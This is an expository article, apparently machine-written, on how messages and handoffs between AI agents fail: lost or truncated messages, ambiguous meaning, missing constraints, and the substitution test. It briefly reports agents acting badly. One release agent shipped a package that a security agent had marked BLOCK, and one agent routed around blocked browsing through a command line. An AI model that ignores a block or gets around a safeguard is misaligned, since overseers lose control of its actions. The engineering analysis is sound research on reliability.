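# Communication Protocols and Handoffs as the Cause of Failure in Multi-Agent AI Systems

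## What agents exchange and how the exchange can fail

A multi-agent AI system consists of several AI agents that work on one task by exchanging messages. A shop might use one agent to read complaints, another to check them against its rules and a third to make payments. A software team might use one agent to split a programming job among several others. Unlike a single agent, such a system can fail even when every agent does its own work acceptably, because the agents exchange faulty messages or fail to pass on needed information.

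### Agents, handoffs and protocols

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the result. Two agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect what the other does or knows, for example through a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit.

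Often an orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, breaks the task into parts, assigns them and combines the results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this arrangement as a hub with spokes. They point out that the agents at the ends of the spokes generally cannot see the whole task, only what the orchestrator passed on. In systems without a hub, the agents work in a line or talk to whichever peers they need. The pattern of who passes messages to whom is the system's topology.

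A handoff is the point at which one agent passes unfinished work to another, with some account of its state, such as what the customer wanted, what has already happened and which actions are not yet allowed. How much information can be lost depends on how the builders set up the handoff. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents across their business. The main exception was coding tools, in which a lead agent starts worker agents for parts of a job. In the customer-service systems they saw, an agent that routes a query to a specialist typically hands over the entire original context. This leaves little room for misunderstanding, while a summary written by the sending agent leaves much more.

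A protocol is a set of agreed rules for which messages the parties may send, in what form and order, and what each message requires the receiver to do. A schema is a narrower, machine-checkable description of the fields and types a message must have. A schema for refunds might require an order number, an amount and a three-letter currency code, so a simple program can reject a message that lacks any of these before a model reads it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for how an AI application finds and uses external tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, is an open standard for how separate agents find each other and pass tasks to one another.

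### Why agents send prose

Ordinary programs mostly exchange records in formats their programmers fixed in advance. In a payment program, for example, the third field might hold an amount in cents, and the program rejects anything else. The network adds safeguards, such as checksums that detect damaged data and timers that trigger a resend when no reply arrives.

Agents often exchange open-ended natural language, which each receiver interprets for itself. Earlier agents used formal languages, chiefly KQML in the 1990s and later FIPA-ACL, which depended on hand-built vocabularies of concepts. In *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of 18 agent protocols, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) judge these languages rich in meaning but too rigid for open-ended work. Natural language is more flexible because a language model can sensibly interpret an instruction that nobody foresaw.

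When agents exchange messages in prose, a damaged message usually still reads as normal text. A missing field in a record makes a check fail, but a paragraph can read well with a sentence missing. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central difference between agents and older distributed software. An agent can receive and process a message whose content is incomplete, out of date or attached to the wrong task. The result is often a silent failure, one that raises no error when it happens.

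Messages can also combine structured fields with prose. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a flight request that correctly specifies the protocol version, sender, receiver and a task called "book_flight". The request itself is a sentence asking for a flight to New York next Tuesday, which leaves the airport and the exact date unclear. The receiving agent can guess, ask or give up, and the structured fields don't specify which it should do.

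### Four levels of an exchange

Yuan and colleagues sort agent communication into three layers, by analogy with human conversation: whether the signal gets through, whether both sides share a grammar, and whether they mean the same thing. Most of the protocols in their survey, they find, do well on the first two and leave much of the third to whoever builds the application. (The ratings come mainly from specifications and stated design goals, without tests of running systems.)

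The older agent languages KQML and FIPA-ACL also labelled each message with a performative, a word such as "request" or "inform" that names the act the message performs. The label matters because a sentence like "The ice is thin" can be a remark or a warning, and the listener needs to know which. Fleming and colleagues want a standard registry of such labels, with entries like REQUEST, AGREE, REFUSE and INFORM, and note that A2A's task requests and status updates already behave somewhat like them.

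An exchange between agents can fail at four levels. It fails at delivery if the message does not arrive whole and on time, and at form if fields are missing or of the wrong type. It fails at meaning if the sender and receiver interpret the message differently, and at force if the receiver does not know what it must or must not do.

Suppose a shop sells in euros and dollars. A customer writes that her 480-dollar coffee machine arrived broken, that she wants a refund, and that she has since cancelled the card she paid with. An intake agent summarises her email for a policy agent. The policy agent checks the case against the refund rules and sends its ruling to a payment agent, which issues the refund.

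Suppose first that the intake agent writes a correct summary, but the connection breaks off before the last sentence, which says that the customer's card was cancelled. The shortened message is still grammatical, and most refund requests don't mention a cancelled card, so the policy agent has no reason to think anything is missing, and the shop sends the money to the cancelled card. Zhou and colleagues deliberately produced faults like this in more than 29,000 runs by intercepting messages between agents. Across all types of fault, 20.7% of the failures with complete detection records gave no immediate signal that something was wrong. When part of the content was missing, the figure was 76.2%. Late delivery is also a fault, as when a payment agent reads a customer's withdrawal of her claim after it has already paid her.

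Now suppose every message arrives whole, but the policy agent's ruling gives the amount as 480 with no currency. If a schema requires a currency code, the software rejects the ruling and the policy agent has to send it again, so everybody can see the failure. Without such a schema, the payment agent falls back on the shop's default, euros, and pays the wrong sum. The visible kind of failure appears in developers' bug reports. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) analysed 944 reports from 21 projects in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. In one, a manager agent built with the CrewAI framework sent a structured dictionary to a delegation tool whose schema expected plain text. Bug trackers probably undercount failures at this level, since developers can report only what somebody noticed.

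Suppose next that the ruling includes the currency and also carries a note: "Refund approved under the 30-day rule. A sum this size needs a manager's approval." The policy agent means that the claim qualifies but a manager still has to sign. The payment agent reads the note as an approval, takes the second sentence as a general remark about how the shop handles large sums, and sends the payment without the signature. Both readings are plausible, but the manager's signature is a binding constraint, a condition that forbids an action until somebody meets it. A schema would not have caught the error, because the note is valid text in a text field.

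Reid and colleagues, in their 2025 report, give a larger, hypothetical example of the same misreading. An agent that runs a power grid tells an agent that writes public announcements that a substation is now "stable", which to engineers means out of immediate danger but still fragile. The second agent takes the word to mean repaired and announces that residents may use power as normal, and the surge in demand causes a worse blackout. This kind of failure requires only an ordinary word that has different meanings in two professions.

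Even when both agents agree on what a message means, its force, or what the receiver is expected to do about it, can remain unclear. Suppose the payment agent correctly understands that the signature is outstanding. The note describes the situation without assigning the task to anyone, so the payment agent can't tell from it whether to ask a manager itself or hold the money until the policy agent has done so. No agent has an instruction to inform the customer, either. The intake agent's job ended with the summary, the policy agent's with the ruling, and the payment agent's with the transfer. The customer hears nothing and writes again, and the intake agent opens a second claim for the same coffee machine.

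The levels overlap in some cases. A missing currency is a fault of form that causes a fault of meaning, and the remark about the manager could equally be classed under force. The division is useful mainly because the faults need different repairs. Resending a message may recover a lost sentence, but it doesn't help when two agents interpret the same word differently.

### Interface faults, and the agent that should have asked

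An interface fault is a defect in the rules or content of an exchange rather than in one of the agents. The lost sentence about the card is the clearest case, because the shop could replace the policy agent with a far better one and the sentence would still be missing. Zhou and colleagues use the same idea in their experiments. Their software alters a message in transit and leaves the models' reasoning and the tools alone. In comparison runs, messages pass through the same software unchanged, so the altered message is the only deliberate difference.

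Outside a laboratory, it is harder to tell whether a failure comes from the interface or from an agent, and doing so takes a method of its own. One objection to the distinction itself is that a competent agent would have noticed the ambiguity and asked. A clerk who receives a refund slip for "480" in a shop with two currencies calls to check which one is meant. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a human travel agent who, when asked for a flight to Springfield, asks whether the customer means Illinois or Massachusetts. On this view, "interface faults" are really failures of the agent's judgment, and better models will eliminate them.

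Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran three models through 100 sessions each of office tasks with a piece of information removed, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In a separate test, agents that learned the true goal a tenth of the way through a task did almost as well as agents that had it from the start, but by 70% of the way through, the information no longer helped.

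The habit appears to persist in later models. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 20,160 trials with them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks with vague or missing goals, context or constraints. When constraints were vague or missing, the completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full specifications, but the share of runs that respected the constraints was 73.0 points lower.

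The scoring behind the second number held agents to the original constraints even where the instructions no longer contained them, and no agent can reliably obey a rule it has never received. The drop is therefore better evidence that missing constraints are hard to notice than that agents are careless. This bears directly on the refund, because a task with a missing constraint still looks complete, so the agent can finish it and nothing prompts a question. Huang and colleagues estimate that the questions agents did ask could have rescued much unfinished work but would have left most constraint violations in place. Both studies concern a user's instructions to an agent, so applying their findings to messages between agents is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

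Training is part of the explanation. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), language models learn mainly to answer and much less to judge when they need to ask a question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that instructions alone did not fix this. The models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The paper then used training that rewarded models for knowing when and how to ask. The objector is therefore right to the extent that developers can work on this skill.

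A receiver can ask for missing information only if something shows that it is missing, someone within reach knows the answer, and the rules of the exchange allow a question back. These conditions depend largely on the exchange. Reid and colleagues illustrate the first with a travel assistant that passes a trip to a booking agent. When the assistant sends the request as an accurate sentence that omits the departure airport, the booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive flying from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. When the assistant sends the same request as a form, the airport field is visibly empty, so the booking agent stops and asks.

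Fleming and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet trivia questions with more than one valid reading. It got 35% right when it had to guess and 44% when it could ask for clarification first. But it averaged only 1.10 model calls per question, so it can have asked about at most roughly one question in ten. Accuracy reached 52% with a procedure that supplied the possible readings and required a query whenever the choice between them remained unresolved. On a smaller sample, requiring the query without supplying the readings brought accuracy back down to 35%, about the level of guessing. On flight bookings, where the missing detail was simply an airline the customer had not named, the list made no difference to accuracy. These were single runs, with a simulated respondent that always answered correctly, which made the test easier than most real exchanges.

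## Telling an interface fault from an agent fault

When the shop's payment agent sends 480 euros instead of 480 dollars, the developer who investigates can find where the currency went missing in the message log. But she can't tell from the log whether to write a stricter schema or switch to a better model, because either might have prevented the mistake.

Researchers have mostly approached this problem by reading logs of failed runs and labelling what went wrong. The labels help establish which kinds of failure occur, but they describe symptoms, and a symptom can come from an agent or from the exchange between agents. A few studies go further and change one part of a system at a time to see whether the failure goes away.

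### What the MAST taxonomy counts

Several later studies take their labels from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). To build the taxonomy, six experts read 150 traces, which are full logs of what the agents wrote and did during a run. The traces came from five open-source systems and averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The experts started without a list of expected failures, wrote down what they saw, compared notes, and stopped when further traces showed no new kinds of failure.

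Three annotators then independently labelled 15 of the traces in rounds of five, discussing their disagreements and rewriting the definitions after each round. By the end they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two people would agree on 80% of labels by chance, for instance because most failures are absent from most traces, they need to agree on 97.6% to reach 0.88. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but it covers few traces and comes from people who had spent hours settling on shared definitions.

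The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven systems, too many to label by hand, so OpenAI's o1 language model labelled them. The agreement between o1's labels and the human labels had a kappa of 0.77. o1 missed about a quarter of the failures that people had marked, and people had not marked about one in six of the failures it reported.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
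| System design (44.2%) | Repeats steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Breaks the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Steps outside its role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.35%) | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts from the task | 7.4% |
| | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
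| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Checks the result wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the failures that o1 recorded, and a single run can have several. They come from the third version of the paper, which was first posted in March 2025 and has changed since. Some papers still cite other numbers. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three categories, from just over 200 traces.

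These figures all come from agents that ran on older models, such as GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the small CodeLlama 7B, so there is little reason to expect the same proportions from the models of late 2026.

### Agent or exchange?

The middle category looks like a count of interface faults, but its six modes are a mixed group.

Withheld information is the best candidate for a fault in the exchange. In one trace, a supervisor agent needed a specialist agent to log in to a phone service. The specialist had the required username format but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor kept supplying logins that failed. Cemri and colleagues label this as withholding, but they could as easily have attributed the failure to the supervisor, which never requested the format. A login form that stated the format would have prevented the failed logins despite both agents' lapses.

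A failure to ask for clarification is harder to classify. In another run of the same system, a Spotify agent asked the supervisor for an access token, and the supervisor looked up the account password and used that instead. This looks mostly like the supervisor's mistake, because the request was clear enough and the agents had a channel for questions. Cemri and colleagues had instructed the specialist agents to ask the supervisor whenever they needed clarification. Without such a channel, the same failure would be an interface fault.

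Ignored input is usually the receiver's fault. One agent was told that a painter had painted 5 of 12 rooms and that each room takes 7 hours, and was asked how long the rest would take. It answered 14 hours. A second agent sent it a complete, correct solution that gave 49 hours. The first agent reviewed that solution, rated its confidence in the review at 10 out of 10, and kept its answer. It is hard to see what change to the message would have helped.

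Drift from the task can begin in an exchange if each agent passes on a slightly altered goal, but it didn't begin that way in the published example. The agents were asked how large a concert audience was according to a woman who had reported 48 people. They calculated how many people she had overstated it by and answered 8. Restarted conversations also seem to depend heavily on the model. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company with agents as its staff, on 100 programming tasks. Conversations restarted unexpectedly in 50 runs with CodeLlama and in 2 with Qwen2.5-Coder, a larger model.

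The most common failure mode in the category, action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning, doesn't by definition require a second agent, but the example that Cemri and colleagues give involves a lost message. In HyperAgent, a system for repairing code, a Navigator agent searches the code and reports to a Planner. The Navigator worked out how to fix a bug and wrote the fix into its final answer, but the message that the Planner received contained only a description of the code. In a second HyperAgent run, a fix for a different bug also failed to reach the Planner. Cemri and colleagues label that failure withheld information, and note that the Navigator's job in that run did not include proposing solutions. If the reply format had included a field for suggested fixes, both might have reached the Planner.

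A better message format would most plainly affect two failure modes, unasked questions and withheld information, which make up 7.65% of all labels. Ignored input, drift and contradictory action make up 22.5%.

Some interface faults, however, are in the system design category. One example is agents failing to recognise when to stop. In a maths system, one agent correctly reported that a problem lacked the information needed to solve it. The other replied with a standard message telling it to continue and put the answer in a box. The first agent explained again and got the same message. Neither agent was reasoning badly, but the exchange had no agreed way to declare a problem unsolvable. When Cemri and colleagues later rewrote the prompt, they added an instruction to return "None" in the box in such cases.

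The often-quoted figure that a third of failures happen between agents is therefore hard to interpret. Cemri and colleagues argue that standard formats such as MCP and A2A will often not be enough, because the failures occurred even among agents inside one system talking in plain language. They think agents need to get better at judging what others need to know. Reid and colleagues cite a share of roughly one in three but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, rating handoffs that follow a schema among the most valuable technical investments a company can make in this area.

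The traces don't settle this disagreement. The agents were writing free text, which a schema would replace, so their failures can't show that a schema would not have worked. Cemri and colleagues themselves list standard communication protocols among the remedies for this category. But Reid and colleagues include drift and contradictory action in their one-in-three figure, and a form with required fields seems unlikely to prevent most of those.

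### Newer evidence

More recent work uses better models but gives fewer numbers comparable with the MAST shares. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with agents on models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and held documents the others couldn't see. They describe 20 failure modes, deliberately without claiming rates, and suggest where to repair each one. They include the model among the places to repair for more than half of the modes, and the protocol for about six, such as when two records that should match don't. These are judgments about where a repair would help most, and they did not test the repairs.

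The MAST labels also fit some newer failures poorly. In one of three cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that were supposed to agree on a forecast settled on a midpoint, which matched no single MAST mode. The largest recent count covers joint-decision failures like this one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Typically three, five or seven agents answered a question separately, then saw one another's answers, confidence scores and explanations and could change their own answers, usually for at most five rounds.

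In 94.9% of these debates the agents failed to recover from an error, for example by ignoring a correction. In 83.4% they went wrong in reaching a joint decision, often by agreeing too early. A debate can have both labels. The first figure partly reflects how Pitre and colleagues chose the debates, since a group that still gives a wrong answer after several rounds has by definition not recovered.

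Pitre and colleagues' comparison with 500 debates that ended correctly is more informative. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in both groups, at 35%, while premature agreement appeared in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones. The labelling model didn't know the outcome of the successful debates, but the procedure for the failed ones assumed a failure, so they interpret only the large gaps.

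The messages in these debates were fine, which is what matters for the shop's developer. In 13.5% of all debates on six of the question sets, an agent in the minority had the right answer at the start and the group ended with a wrong one. In 5.8%, such an agent persuaded the group. Every agent could read the correct answer and its explanation, so a schema that guaranteed complete and well-formed messages would have changed nothing.

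A protocol might still have helped, because it can also set when a discussion ends. Most of these debates ended as soon as the agents agreed. A different rule could require the group to answer every dissenting argument before the discussion ends, or could hide the other agents' answers until everyone has voted, as Reid and colleagues recommend. Pitre and colleagues didn't test rules like these. They tried larger groups, assigned roles and a supervising agent, but none significantly reduced the overall failure rate. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. All the debating agents ran on open-weight models, and stronger models may defer to one another less.

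### One agent, one step

The labels in some datasets can only record an agent fault. For Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, annotators recorded which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step the decisive error occurred. In the case of the missing currency, an annotator would have to choose between the policy agent, which wrote "480", and the payment agent, which assumed euros. The format has no place to record that the shop had no rule requiring a currency code. A program that learns to diagnose failures from such labels will therefore always name an agent, and the developer who uses it will fix that agent. The step label still helps her find the right message in the log. Pitre and colleagues count 184 annotations from 127 systems in the dataset, and they list several later datasets that allow more than one cause per run.

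### The substitution test

A developer can learn more by running the same tasks with a changed interface and the original agents, then with the original interface and changed agents. Testing an old and a new model with both an old and a new schema gives four combinations. The success rates below are invented.

| Model | Schema | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 40% | 40% |
| New | Old | 44% | 80% |
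| Old | New | 78% | 80% |
| New | New | 82% | 82% |

In Shop A, the new schema adds 38 points with either model, and the new model adds 4 points with either schema. The schema was the problem, and the shop could keep its old model and lose only 4 points.

In Shop B, the new model alone raises success to 80%, and so does the new schema alone. Making both changes adds only two more points. Perhaps the new model looks up the order, sees that the customer paid in dollars and fills in the currency itself, making up for the poor format. The failures required both the old model and the old schema, so neither can be singled out as the cause. The new model adds 40 points with the old schema and 2 with the new one, an average of 21, and the new schema has the same average. This equal split hides that either change alone produces nearly all of the improvement.

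A developer in Shop B who tries only one change will credit whichever one she tried. Readers of research can make the same mistake, because a large gain from upgrading the model does not show that the interface was sound. The choice between changing the model and changing the schema then depends on practical considerations. The shop can change its schema this week, and the schema will still work if the shop later moves to a cheaper model. If the message comes from another company's agent, the shop may control neither the model nor the schema at the other end.

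The test also needs enough runs. With 100 tasks per combination, the difference between 40 and 44% has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be noise, while a difference of 38 points could not. For a 4-point difference to equal two standard errors, the developer would need about 1,200 tasks per combination. She also has to change only one thing. A new schema usually comes with new instructions that explain it, and if those instructions also describe the task better, she has changed two things.

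### What happens when researchers swap the parts

Published comparisons rarely isolate the message format, but several change the model and the system around it. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on two models, with 100 programming tasks for each of the four pairs. Both systems imitate software companies but divide the work differently. With Qwen2.5-Coder, ChatDev had 34 failures across the six inter-agent modes and MetaGPT had 32. With the much weaker CodeLlama, they had 279 and 139. Using MetaGPT instead of ChatDev halved these failures with the weaker model but made almost no difference with the better one, much as in Shop B.

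The same runs give the reverse result for another failure, in which agents don't recognise when to stop. With Qwen2.5-Coder, this happened in 94 of the 100 ChatDev runs and only 3 of the MetaGPT runs. With CodeLlama, the figures were 97 and 76, so the change of system helped the better model far more. The two systems differ in much besides their messages, including roles and the order of work, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

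There is a further possibility, in which a change works only in combination with another. AG2 is a framework for building agent conversations, and Cemri and colleagues tried it on 200 school-level maths problems, repeating each set-up six times. They replaced its pair of agents with three specialists, one of which had to check the answer before the conversation could end. With GPT-4, accuracy went from 84.75 to 85.50%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With GPT-4o it rose from 84.25 to 88.83%, which was. Switching from GPT-4 to GPT-4o without redesigning the team gained nothing. A developer who had tried each change separately would have dropped both. (Redesign can also help with the model unchanged, as when they rewrote the roles in ChatDev.)

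Shekkizhar and colleagues tried such swaps with current models. Replacing the lead agent, which collects the others' contributions and files the result, changed the scores considerably, while replacing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses. The scoring favours the lead, however, so this difference doesn't establish that the lead matters more. Graders in the legal tasks marked the final document, and in one case a lead that contacted none of its four colleagues still scored 0.75. A substitution test can't detect a communication fault if agents can do well without communicating.

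When a task depended on help from another agent, swapping that agent could give a very clear result. In one run, only one agent had web access, and the others had to ask it who won the 2026 World Cup. An agent running in Cursor, a coding tool, found its built-in browsing blocked and replied that it had no access. In another run, an agent in OpenAI's Codex with the same access sent the request through a command line instead and reported that Spain had won. The first team scored 0 and the second scored 1. Because the models and the software that runs them came largely in fixed pairs, these runs can't show whether the model or the software made the difference, but the fault was on the agent's side.

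Shekkizhar and colleagues also replaced the A2A connection between the agents with a direct relay of messages, and the results did not change systematically. The swap changed only how messages travelled, so it does not show whether other parts of a protocol matter. In the study's software-release tasks, a security agent marked a malicious package with the word BLOCK, and the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. The message had arrived and was clear, but no rule in the exchange obliged the release agent to stop.

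## Messages lost, delayed or cut short

The simplest failure in an exchange is a message that arrives late, incomplete or not at all. Researchers can study this failure more cleanly than the others because they can damage a message on purpose without changing the agents. Computer networks have long had checks and automatic resends, but these protect data on its way between computers. A message can still arrive exactly as sent and lack a sentence that the receiver needed.

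### Why checksums and retries are not enough

A checksum is a number that the sending computer calculates from the bits of a message and sends along with it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the data if the two numbers differ.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explained why a network can't guarantee a correct result with its own checks alone. Their example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network may drop or alter data, but the disk may also misread the file, a program may make a mistake while copying it into memory, or either computer may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network removes only the first of these threats. To make sure the copy is correct, the program has to read it back from the second disk and compare its checksum with the original's. That comparison also catches network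 errors, so the network's own checks only save time by making restarts rarer. The general rule, known as the end-to-end principle, is that only the applications at the two ends of an exchange know enough to ensure that it worked.

The paper describes a case at MIT, where a network checked each packet of data on every hop between gateways, the computers that joined its local networks. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was stored in a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

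With agents, much more can go wrong outside the part of the path that the checksum covers. Suppose the shop's intake agent reaches its output length limit, and its summary of the customer's email stops before the sentence about the cancelled card. The network calculates its checksum from the shortened text and delivers that text intact, so nothing triggers a resend. When a connection breaks partway through a message, the packets that arrived still pass their checks, and the receiving program has to detect that the rest is missing.

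The copying program can at least compare two files that should be identical. The policy agent can check the summary only by going back to the customer's email, and even then the two are supposed to differ.

The principle also applies to receipts and retries. A network can confirm that a refund request reached the payment agent's computer, but only the payment agent can report whether it paid. If it has paid but its reply is late, and the policy agent asks again, the customer may get two refunds. The network can remove duplicates it created, but it treats two requests from an application as separate messages. The payment agent can recognise the repeat only if both requests carry the same identifier, such as a claim number.

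Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern when they disturbed the network beneath a group of agents in 3,600 runs. Duplicated packets didn't directly cause duplicated requests, but software retries consistently did. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted content, and 36% of the runs showed none of the symptoms tracked. When symptoms did appear, the cause often couldn't be identified from them. A fixed delay caused a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%, and lost packets and broken connections could also cause timeouts.

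### Damaging messages on purpose

The main experiment in the same study bypasses the network and damages the messages directly. It traces each fault from its source to the symptom the receiver sees, the consequence in the system and the outcome of the task. In the shop, the source might be a dropped connection and the symptom a summary missing its last sentence. The consequence is that the policy agent approves a refund to a cancelled card, and the outcome is that the customer doesn't get her money.

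An interceptor, a program that sits between the agents, acts after the sender has finished a message and before the receiver reads it. It can drop the message, hold it back, replace it with an older one, change its content, or remove required information while leaving the rest readable. The researchers used it at three points:

- **Action requests**, which ask an agent or a tool to do something.
- **Observations**, which bring back the result, such as the contents of a web page.
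- **Evidence handoffs**, which carry an agent's findings to the agent that checks them or makes the decision.

They left the very first assignment of the task alone, because losing it could stop the work from starting at all.

The 100 tasks came from five domains: online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The agents worked in one of three topologies. In the sequential topology, a planner instructed a worker, the worker sent its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reported to an agent that made the final decision. The flat topology was the same, except that the worker's evidence also went directly to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical topology, a supervisor gave the worker its task, received the evidence and made the decision itself. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B, none of which is among the strongest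 models of 2026.

In the main experiment, each task ran without a fault, with a lost action request, and with each of five faults in the evidence handoff. Three repetitions of every combination made 18,900 runs, and smaller experiments brought the total above 29,000. The researchers checked the logs and found that the planned fault had not reached its target in 318 runs of the main experiment, usually because the work had already ended. That left 15,882 runs with a fault.

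Of these, 80.2% ended in task failure. Success rates differed widely between topologies, at 53.0% in the flat one, 3.3% in the sequential one and 3.2% in the hierarchical one. In 1,457 runs, the task succeeded even though the fault had a recorded consequence, such as a decision based on wrong evidence.

For some tasks, a correct answer counted only if the expected evidence was delivered with it. In one forum task, the interceptor removed three required pieces of evidence, the verifier accepted the message anyway, and the final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure. The failure rates are therefore probably higher than they would be if only the answer were scored, though a shop that has to justify its refunds might prefer the stricter standard.

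### Which faults stay silent

Whether a failure raised an alarm depended mostly on whether the damaged message could still pass for a normal one.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Out-of-date evidence | 10.0% |
| Action request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

When a message fails to arrive, an agent that needs it can't continue, and the software usually reports a problem. Messages with part of their content missing accounted for 69.6% of all silent failures. Overall, 20.7% of the 8,335 failures whose logs showed how the system had handled the fault were silent. The rate among the other failures could be different.

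AgentChaos, a tool that damages the replies agents receive from their language models, gave a similar result in tests on five agent systems. The systems usually detected server errors and timeouts and retried the request. Cutting a reply to 30% of its length did the most damage, but attempts to diagnose this fault from the agents' output were right only 4.3% of the time. The project's developers say people tend to blame the model instead.

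*AgentCheck* (2026) tested how five agents, built on models such as Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini, handled faulty tool results, with ten trials for each kind of fault. The agents handled an average of 8.6 to 10 of the ten trials when a tool failed outright, but 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data.

These faults are also hard to find afterwards. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), language models read logs from five systems and tried to identify which fault someone had introduced and where. Their accuracy was low at both, although it improved for some faults when they could compare the log with a matching reference run. A developer investigating a real failure often has no such run.

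### Why a second route helps

The flat topology did better because the worker's findings also went directly to the deciding agent, so they still arrived if the message to the verifier was lost. When the evidence handoff failed, switching from the sequential to the flat topology turned 584 failed runs into successes and caused no successful runs to fail, a gain of 66.5 percentage points.

The second route begins only after the worker has gathered its evidence, so it barely helped with earlier faults, such as the worker never receiving its instructions. When messages were lost or damaged at these earlier stages, the topologies differed by less than one percentage point.

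Two choices in the experiment favored the flat topology. The worker sent the copy on the direct route before the interceptor could act on it, so that route never failed in the main experiment. Five of the six fault conditions affected the evidence handoff, the only place where the second route could help. The gap between 53% and 3% therefore reflects this mix of faults, and it would have been smaller if more of the faults had been lost requests.

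An agent can also recover lost information by looking it up again, as in the website administration tasks. These are the success rates with DeepSeek V4 Flash when one message was lost, counting only tasks that succeeded when there was no fault.

| Topology | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
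| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks, the worker moves through a site step by step, so if it misses one page of results, the data may appear again at a later step. In the sequential and hierarchical topologies, 110 runs lost an observation. A later table of data arrived in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. By the evidence handoff, the worker had stopped browsing, and no agent looked again. In the forum, software and office tasks, no agent looked again at any stage, and every comparable run that lost a request or an observation failed.

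The second route did little to reduce silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs with the sequential topology and 16.6% with the flat one. Because the flat topology removed most of the visible failures, silent ones made up about half of those that remained. On software tasks in the flat topology, removing part of the evidence caused failure every time, while altering it caused failure in only 3.1% of runs. In the shopping tasks, altering evidence caused failure in 99.6% of runs and removing part of it in 53.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how each task uses its evidence. The final decision in the software tasks requires specific pieces of evidence, which a partial message may lack. In the shopping tasks, the purchase may already have gone through, so the damage affects only whether the system accepts it.

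A topology's name is a poor guide to how well it will cope with faults. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* introduced mistakes into agents' responses and found that a hierarchical structure did best, with a drop in performance of 5.5%, against 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. But in that hierarchy the two agents under the leader also talked to each other, so one could question the other's work. The hierarchy in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had only one worker and one route for its evidence.

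### A different topology or a different model

A larger version of the previous section's substitution test compared changing the topology with changing the model on 1,408 sets of matched faulted runs. Switching to the flat topology recovered 19.3 to 27.0% of the original failures, depending on the comparison, while changing the model recovered 0.2 to 4.5%. The two changes mostly recovered different runs.

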